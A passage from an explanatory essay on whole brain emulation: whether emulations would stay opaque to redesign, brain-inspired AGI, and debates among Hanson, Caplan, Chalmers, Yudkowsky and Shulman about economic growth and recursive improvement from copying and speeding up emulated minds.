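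If that is right, the brain's recipe may be compact because it is tangled. A part that does six jobs takes less room than six separate parts, but an engineer has to understand all six jobs before changing it. Smigrodzki could then be right about the recipe's size and Hanson about how long it would take to understand. Hanson's theory still needs testing, and he proposes checking whether code written by programs is even more modular than code written by people, and rots even faster. A programmer who commented on the post said this matched his experience, but Hanson had not found data on it.

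### Learning rules and what they produce

Byrnes accepts that evolved systems can be nearly impossible to understand in detail, but he doesn't think engineers need that understanding. His example is the rhythm of the lobster's stomach, which researchers still can't fully explain, even though an engineer can write a rhythm in a single line of code.

He argues that the same holds for anything useful a brain circuit does. However strange the mechanism, people can find out what it achieves and write their own program to achieve it. He is most confident about the neocortex, the large, folded part of the brain's surface. He describes it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts events and chooses actions that bring rewards.

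A learning rule can be very simple, even when the results are not. One standard rule for predicting rewards is

new prediction = old prediction + 0.1 × (actual reward − old prediction)

An animal that expects nothing from a lever gets one drop of juice each time it presses. If each press moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward the amount it received, the prediction rises to 0.1 drops, then 0.19, then 0.271, and reaches about 0.88 after 20 presses. If the juice stops, the prediction falls again. Some neurons that release dopamine seem to signal the difference between the amount received and the amount predicted. This rule takes only a few minutes to understand, but after rules of this kind have adjusted trillions of synapses for twenty years, the result is a table of numbers that nobody can read.

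An emulation that forms memories has to include whatever changes its synapses, so its owner would already have the brain's learning rules in one sense. But the database might describe these changes as a hundred chemical reactions in each synapse. A researcher would have to work out what the chemistry is for to discover that the reactions are together equivalent to something like the equation above. An emulation would make that much easier, because the researcher could read every synapse before and after a lesson.

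The argument is less convincing for intelligence than for the lobster. Programmers can write a rhythm in one line of code because they already know how to make one. But they can't work out how the neocortex learns so much from so few examples just from knowing that it predicts events and seeks rewards. Byrnes says the neocortex uses techniques that nobody understands yet, and he calls his expectation of success within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He knows that many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries, but suspects they mean explaining every mechanism in it.

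Others dispute that the brain has one general way of learning. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* quotes a rival view from evolutionary psychology, that the mind is "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". On this view, people have separate inherited machinery for recognising faces, choosing mates, watching for predators and much else. An engineer would have to discover each program separately, and leaving out a few might produce a mind with gaps that nobody noticed for years.

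Byrnes accepts something like this for the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which he thinks contain our instincts. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others. Evolution would have kept it because it was useful on balance, but its purpose would have no neat explanation. He thinks human intelligence could be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a worm with a hundred neurons, because engineers know which abilities they want from a human mind. Any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident or might save the animal once in five generations.

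### Raising an emulated infant

Someone who understood the learning rules could try to grow a new mind instead of writing an adult one. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the owner of an emulation has the update rule f and the state x of an adult brain. To grow a mind, the owner needs the state of a newborn brain.

Scanning a newborn's brain would take the least understanding. If the scan destroyed the tissue, engineers would presumably need the brain of an infant who had died. They would also need a better update rule than an adult emulation requires, because a baby's brain roughly doubles in size in its first year and forms huge numbers of new synapses, many of which later disappear. An emulation designed only for adults might leave out most of this growth. Even if the scan worked, engineers would have copied a person who had learned very little rather than designed a new mind.

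Engineers might get closer to a new design by using statistics. They could scan many infant brains, measure how often one type of neuron connects to another at each distance, and then generate a brain at random with the same frequencies. It would not be a copy of anyone's brain, and nobody would have to know what the connections do. This might work for the neocortex if Byrnes is right that it is fairly uniform. It would probably fail for circuits that need exact wiring, such as those that control a baby's breathing or sucking.

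Engineers could copy those circuits from one child and generate only the cortex. They wouldn't need to understand the parts that Smigrodzki and Byrnes both regard as the most tangled. The copied and generated parts would have to learn to work together, which should be easier in a young brain. But nobody has tried anything like this, even in an animal.

The emulated infant would also need a body, a world to explore and people to look after it. At a thousand times human speed, twenty years of childhood and education would take about a week. Its parents, teachers and friends would have to be emulations too, so that they could run just as fast. The child alone would experience 175,000 hours during its upbringing. An owner could avoid this by copying an adult who already has the skills.

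Growing minds would therefore make sense mainly if they turned out better than the adults available for copying. A designer might give a child more neurons or a faster learning rule, as Byrnes fears. But finding out which changes helped would be slow. A design could produce a healthy five-year-old who developed a serious mental illness at 19, as sometimes happens to people. Testing 100 designs up to the age of 20 would take 2,000 years of experienced time in total, and every failed design would have been tested on a child who could not have agreed to the experiment.

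### Borrowing from the brain without copying a person

An engineer who can write the brain's learning rules may not need to simulate neurons. Byrnes uses "brain-inspired AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a program that uses the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms but not its spikes or chemistry. It would learn from whatever data its designers chose and would not be a copy of any person.

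Such a program would also need goals. In Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. Very roughly, the steering system supplies drives such as hunger and the wish for company, and the learning system finds ways to satisfy them. An emulation comes with both. The designers of a brain-inspired AI could copy the learning system, which Byrnes considers easier to understand, and choose its drives themselves.

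*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* warns that an AI based on only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human. Some critics of emulation research add that finding a mechanism that works is much easier than finding the one people have, because engineers can measure usefulness more easily than likeness to a human. A program might therefore learn as well as people do long before anyone could give it the instincts that make most people care about each other.

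Brain-like AI also needs less information about brains than emulation does. An emulation has to include what one person's synapses have stored, but a program that only borrows a learning rule doesn't. Salamon says better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the three things emulation depends on, would all help build brain-like AI too. Smigrodzki thought AI researchers hardly needed neuroscience, since experiments on code are much faster than experiments on mice. He expected general AI long before anyone emulated a mouse.

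Hanson's analogy contrasts running an old program unread with understanding it well enough to write a new one, but modern AI systems are made in another way. Engineers choose a network and a learning rule, train the network on a lot of data, and get abilities that they can't trace to particular weights. Smigrodzki saw AlphaGo as evidence that a fairly simple process can produce a very complicated mind. A commenter on *How Good 99% Brains?* argued that Hanson should compare emulation with "feed lots of data to an intelligently selected learning algorithm" and not with writing an AI by hand. The success of training weakens the claim that people must understand thought before they can make a new thinker. It doesn't show that they could derive a generic mind from a collection of emulations, because the engineers who trained these systems didn't start with a brain. Training also doesn't produce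 a mind that is easier to take apart, because the engineers have the weights and the update rules but don't know what the parts or the whole mean, much like the owners of an emulation.

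## How these limits would affect the speed of technological change

Even if nobody could merge emulations, exchange their parts or redesign them, owners could still copy them and run them faster than a human brain. Either would speed up invention, because far more thinking would happen each calendar year.

Technology could advance because there are more minds, because they run faster, or because they think better. People could copy emulations and speed them up without understanding them, so the lack of understanding would mainly limit the growth that comes from better thinking.

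### Growth from copying alone

Hanson's growth forecast depends almost entirely on copying. He starts from the fact that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. In his 2012 talk, he points out that factories can produce machines very quickly but nobody can produce people quickly, and that one person with a thousand machines isn't much more productive than one with 500.

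A standard economic formula shows how much copying would change this. Output is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the stock of machines and buildings and L is the amount of labour. Doubling K raises output by only 26% if L stays the same, but doubling both doubles output. Doubling the number of human workers takes decades, while doubling the number of emulations takes only more computers and copied files. The economy can then double as fast as it can duplicate its equipment, even without new ideas.

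Suppose an emulation runs on a $1,000 computer and earns $1,000 a month after electricity and rent. An owner who spends all the earnings on more computers will double the number of emulations every month. Wages will fall as emulations multiply, so this pace can last only if computers get cheaper too.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson estimates that making workers in factories could by itself easily double or quadruple the growth rate. He adds that the cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker will fall just as fast. A faster-growing economy will also buy more computers and put more effort into improving them, so costs should fall faster still. He stresses that none of this requires machines to become more intelligent, so opaque emulations would be enough.

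Hanson uses past growth rates to estimate how fast such an economy would grow. By his reckoning, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years after the invention of farming. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If the next transition is similar, he writes, the economy will double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures suggest a slightly slower pace, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives doubling times of about three weeks and three months. At one doubling a month, the slow end of his range, the economy would be 4,096 times larger after a year.

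Two past transitions are very little evidence for a law of growth. The hunting figure is also rough, because it comes from assuming steady growth from about 10,000 protohumans to four million people over two million years. Hanson agrees that the older eras are speculative, but he thinks ignoring the pattern would be foolish.

Hanson expects the economy to settle into a new, faster rate of growth once emulations arrive, rather than accelerate continuously. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he accepts that there would be a vast range of ways to expand and reorganise minds, and that a richer economy would be better able to explore them. But he expects people to find the easy improvements first, as they usually do, and the rest to be very hard.

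The age of em might not last long. Replying to a critic on Econlib, an economics website, Hanson refers to "the year or two that comprises the age of em". The futurist Giulio Prisco (2016), in *Paradiso and Inferno in Robin Hanson's 'The Age of EM'*, quotes the book's explanation that within a year or two the economy might have doubled another ten times, and might then be ready for a new era in which it doubles in hours. By Hanson's count, the hunting, farming and industrial economies doubled nine, seven and ten times respectively, so ten doublings would be about as many as any of them had.

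### Caplan's bottlenecks

The critic was Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, who thinks monthly doubling is absurd. He argues on Econlib that "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" would slow growth long before it reached that speed. Zoning rules might be enough. Even the friendliest governments impose plenty of regulations, and good locations and natural resources are limited. He considers a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling generous, even if somebody builds emulations. In another Econlib post, he predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

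Hanson replied that people could have made the same argument against the earlier transitions. Obstacles probably delayed farming and industry, but people eventually overcame them. He also thinks a city or nation would have a strong reason to remove its obstacles if doing so might soon let it dominate the world. Caplan answered that removing some bottlenecks once isn't enough, because an economy that keeps doubling every month runs into new ones faster and faster.

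Suppose factories can double the number of computers every month, but the supply of electricity takes a year to double. Once the spare electricity is used up, the number of running emulations can double only once a year, no matter how many computers the factories make. The number of emulations can keep doubling every month only if the supply of everything they need does too. Otherwise, the slowest-growing input will limit their growth.

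In a comment on the shorter post, Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year with sufficiently advanced technology. He meant molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision. Another commenter thought monthly doubling perfectly reasonable, because an emulation needs only hardware, electricity, real estate and a network connection. He added that the emulations' politics could run a thousand times faster, which would help with Caplan's regulations if emulations wrote them.

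Neither Caplan nor Hanson calculated a probability from evidence. Caplan predicts that at least 95% of economists who study growth data would agree with him, but he doesn't report asking any. He seems right about the general point that the speed of the slowest necessary factory matters more than the average speed of factories. This would apply just as much to emulations that everyone understood, though understanding them could make some bottlenecks less severe. For instance, if an engineer could design a mind that used a tenth of the electricity, the same power stations could support ten times as many minds.

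### What speed adds

If the cost of an emulation is proportional to its speed, an owner can run a thousand emulations at human speed or one at a thousand times human speed for the same money, and get the same total amount of thinking. The thousand copies can examine a thousand ideas at once, but they can't do much to shorten work in which each step depends on the one before. The single fast emulation can do thirty years of such work in eleven days.

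In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. He describes how speed alone might increase ever more quickly. In his example, engineers double the speed of computers every two years, then start running on the computers they design. After the first doubling, which takes two years, they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doublings after that take six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series would be over in four years.

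Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would eventually stop this. He takes this version of the argument from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. The argument requires only that the engineers know how to design chips, not that they understand their own brains.

Emulated engineers also have to get their chips made, which could slow them down long before they reach any limit in physics. If a factory takes three months to produce a new chip, an engineer running a thousand times faster than a human experiences the wait as 250 years. Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for physical processes. Thinking a thousand times faster shortens the project from 100 days to slightly more than 10, making it only about ten times faster. Hanson expects people to avoid some of this delay by spending more money. For example,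 the engineers could order a hundred different chips at once instead of testing each one before designing the next.

### Why more accurate copies are not cleverer

During the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the world of emulations as "just more of the same but faster". He called emulations nonrecursive, whereas in a recursive process each improvement makes the improver better at finding the next one. He wrote that emulations are only people in silicon instead of carbon, and the change of material did not impress him much.

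Chalmers reached a similar view two years later through a more formal argument. He asks whether AI as intelligent as an average human would soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+. His argument that it would goes as follows:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will create it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
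2. If they create it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers who have trained a human-level AI can look for a better learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Sexual reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't necessarily produce more intelligent children.

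He says that brain emulation is not obviously extendible either. Suppose the first emulation of a mathematician makes a mistake in one of every ten proofs she would get right. A better scan reduces this to one in a hundred, and a better model of her neurons to one in a thousand. Each emulation is a better mathematician than the last, but they only approach her ability, and even a perfect copy will fail to prove a theorem that was too hard for her.

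Chalmers then considers ways round this. Emulations running on faster hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than people could without them. Engineers might be able to modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent. Researchers might also learn enough about thought from simulated brains to build something better. He concludes that emulation won't be enough by itself but would probably be a great help in finding an extendible method, so he still thinks human-level AI would lead to AI+, even if emulation came first.

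If nobody understood how emulations work, owners could still run them faster or in clusters. They could also look for helpful modifications by trial and error, though this would have the same limits as selection for ability. But researchers could not learn the principles of thought from them. Until that changed, fast emulations trying to write a cleverer mind would have few advantages over human AI researchers apart from having more time and greater numbers.

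Even so, the average quality of researchers could rise a lot without AI+. Commenting on Hanson's side of the debate, Shulman imagined a project with a workforce equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns. Hanson suspects that choosing the best people would help less than one would expect from their records. Some scientists publish many more papers than others partly because they were in the right field at the right time. A young copy of a famous physicist might do much worse in neuroscience.

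Understanding emulations would not guarantee runaway improvement either. That would also require what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent designers can always make proportionately more intelligent successors. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on, for a total gain of only about 21%.

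### Researchers who make researchers cheaper

Emulations might also feed back into their own numbers. If some of them work on emulation software and find a way to run each emulation with less computing, the same computers can run more researchers, who can then look for further savings. Shulman described this process mathematically in a guest post during the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. His model has three quantities:

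- s, the stock of knowledge, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation design
- h is the amount of computing hardware available to the project
- e is the effective number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run

Knowledge grows at the rate at which researchers work, so ds/dt = h × e(s). Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run, so growth can accelerate only if e rises. He does not say how e depends on s. This illustration assumes that e is proportional to s^r, so a higher r means that each addition to knowledge does more to increase the number of researchers. It also assumes that s starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year.

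| r | Months for each of the first three doublings of s | s after two years | Time until e is 1,000 times its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 14, 20 | 4 | almost 2,000 years |
| 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 7.4 | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 7, 5, 3.5 | no finite value | 1.8 years |

When r is 0.5, each doubling of knowledge takes about 40% longer than the one before. When r is 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. When r is 1.5, each doubling is quicker than the last, and by the end of the second year the equation gives no finite answer. Small differences in how much the researchers benefit from their own discoveries therefore greatly change the speed of progress.

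Opacity could lower r by preventing emulations from becoming better researchers. This is one of two ways e can rise; the other is fitting more emulations onto the same hardware. Suppose the number of emulations per unit of hardware grows as s^0.8 and their quality as s^0.4. Then r is 1.2, and knowledge becomes infinite after five years. If opacity prevents any increase in quality, r falls to 0.8, and knowledge grows only 32-fold in five years.

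But savings in computing could keep r high even if quality never improved. In this example, r would be 1.2 if the number of emulations grew as s^1.2. Researchers might find large savings quickly while the first emulations contain a lot of surplus detail, though Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily anyone could remove it. So an explosion in the amount of research doesn't strictly require anybody to understand thought. Yudkowsky's description of emulations as nonrecursive is therefore too strong if he meant that they couldn't speed up their own progress. He argued during the debate that whoever has the cheapest emulations can do the cheapest research into lowering their cost further.

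The savings have to end somewhere, however. Suppose that removing all the surplus detail allows 1,000 times as many researchers to run on the same hardware, and that going further would require understanding the emulation. Even with r at 1.5, e would reach this ceiling after 1.8 years, when s was 100. Knowledge would then grow at a steady 1,000 a year, reaching 300 by the end of the second year, which is very fast but no longer explosive. Opacity might affect how soon progress stops accelerating more than how quickly it takes off.

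Hardware could matter as much as r. Shulman thinks a few thousand people will already be making good progress on the software by the time an emulation costs less than a human engineer. A government could then take over a large share of its country's server farms and run many millions of emulated engineers. With a thousand times as much hardware, everything in the table happens a thousand times faster, so even with r at 0.5, e reaches 1,000 times its starting value in two years instead of 2,000. A private company could raise money for hardware by selling music, books and computer games that its emulations had created, without telling customers who made them.

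Hanson objected that a company's own emulations would not give it cheap research. Every hour an emulation spends on research is an hour the company could have sold, so the true cost is the market price. Shulman answered that if only one company knew how to make cost-effective emulations, it would get a far higher return on its research than anyone else, which would justify the cost. Their disagreement affects how much hardware goes into research. If Hanson is right, the company might rent out most of its emulations, and h would stay small.

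Hanson also believes that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In some measured cases, he says, progress grew roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. If s stands for useful knowledge instead of researcher-years, the equation becomes ds/dt = √(h × e), and r would have to be greater than 2, not 1, for knowledge to run away. A thousandfold increase in hardware would at first make research only about 32 times faster.

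### How long an emulation would stay opaque

Researchers who lived a thousand years for every calendar year would have a lot of time to study emulations. In their debate, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine spending a hundred subjective years studying relevant work in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran a thousand times faster than a human. He asked whether Hanson would really be unable to write a superhuman AI within a month. The copies would do about 83 million years of work in that time. They could also experiment on working emulations to find out exactly how minds work.

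These researchers could speed up their subjects as well as themselves, whereas chip engineers have to wait for a factory. But the subjects would need hardware too. If every researcher kept ten emulations running at the same speed for experiments, researchers would get only one-eleventh of the computing, and Shulman's 83 million years would shrink to fewer than eight million, which still seems like a great deal of research.

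Hanson has argued that reading tangled object code teaches people very little about how to write new code, and he doubts that inspecting emulations could even double the speed of AI research relative to other kinds of innovation. He measures the time needed in doublings of the economy. Judging by past progress, he estimated that AI researchers would take two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical part of their field. At one doubling every 15 years, the economy would double 20 times in three centuries. If emulations arrive when half of the work is done, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubles every month.

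Hanson then adjusts his figure of ten doublings. If experiments on emulations doubled the speed of AI research, only five doublings would remain. But if half of the economy's growth came from making more emulations instead of from new ideas, the economy would double twice for each doubling's worth of innovation, so ten doublings would become twenty. The estimate is for AI in general. However, researchers who fully understood emulations could presumably use that knowledge to write a new mind, so Hanson must expect emulations to stay at least partly opaque for about as long.

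Opacity could therefore last only five to twenty calendar months, but many lifetimes as emulations experience time. Hanson expects typical emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling. Five doublings would then give them at least five centuries in which nobody could redesign them, and twenty would give them at least two thousand years. So he can assume that emulations stay opaque for a whole era even though he says the era may be over in a year or two.

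He also doubts that anybody could at first pay for the largest research programmes. A million researchers running at a million times human speed would need as much hardware as a trillion emulations at human speed. If the economy began with the equivalent of ten billion emulations and devoted 1% of its labour to the project, it would have to double about thirteen times before that share was large enough.

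A much smaller programme might be enough, though. A thousand researchers running at a thousand times human speed need only as much hardware as a million ordinary emulations. If a thousand people would take 300 years to understand the brain, these researchers could do it in about 110 days, provided their experiments kept up. Hanson would reply that doubling researchers' speed doesn't double useful innovation, because most innovation comes from people who build and use things, not from formal research. That may well be true of cars and office software, but it is less convincing for neuroscience, because an employer could use an emulated accountant for years without learning what any of its neurons do.

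The disagreement is partly about how much work remains. If today's researchers would need a few centuries to understand a brain, fast emulations could plausibly finish within a year, perhaps before the economy had doubled ten times. If today's researchers would need 100,000 years because the brain contains so many separate mechanisms, even researchers running at a thousand times human speed would need a century. Nobody has a good way to choose between these figures. Growth could also speed up long before the work was complete, since researchers who understood only how an emulation maintains its attention might be able to make it a better engineer.

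### If other AI comes first

Hanson assumed in 2008 that there would be emulations but no other kind of human-level machine intelligence, and the forecasts for his later book depend on a similar assumption. He estimated that AI would take centuries by extrapolating from the progress he had seen before large language models existed. A reader has since told him that the argument has aged badly.

Prisco doubted the assumption when the book came out. He expected emulation and AI to develop at a similar pace, with advances in each helping the other, but he would have bet on AI arriving first. In that case, the world described in *The Age of Em* would never exist in that form. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* also argues that a brain-like AI is likely to come first, because designing one takes less knowledge of the brain than copying a brain exactly.

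According to the same article, Hanson still believed in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap human-level AI. He and some other researchers thought such AI might be more than a century away, while many others expected it before 2050 or even 2030. Hanson gave talks on *The Age of Em* in 2026, including one at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

Hanson's growth forecast depends less on emulations than it once did. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he predicts that the economy may double every few months or faster after a transition of about a decade. He thinks the most likely cause is AI, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations" but perhaps in more alien forms. His reasons for expecting rapid growth apply to any machine that can do most human jobs, because owners could copy it as cheaply as an emulation and its costs would fall with the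 price of computers.

If such an AI came first, the opacity of emulations would slow technological change much less. The economy would already have many artificial workers before anyone scanned a brain. Chalmers also thinks machine learning is probably extendible, so engineers could look for better minds by improving an AI's training even if they couldn't redesign an emulation. The AI could also study emulations, and might figure out how they work soon after somebody built the first one.

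Hanson expects emulations to find work despite these limits. He thinks the brain is so well integrated that artificial software would need unrealistically large investments to match it on the tasks it does best. Emulations could then stay competitive in many jobs for a long time, especially since they would run on the same fast hardware as other software. In the book he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being useful, allowing for the possibility that his main assumptions are wrong. He later raised this to 80%, and said the scenario would still be fairly relevant if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income soon after they appeared. In that case, limits on redesigning emulations would hold back some occupations, but the speed of technological change would depend mostly on whoever earned the other 90%.
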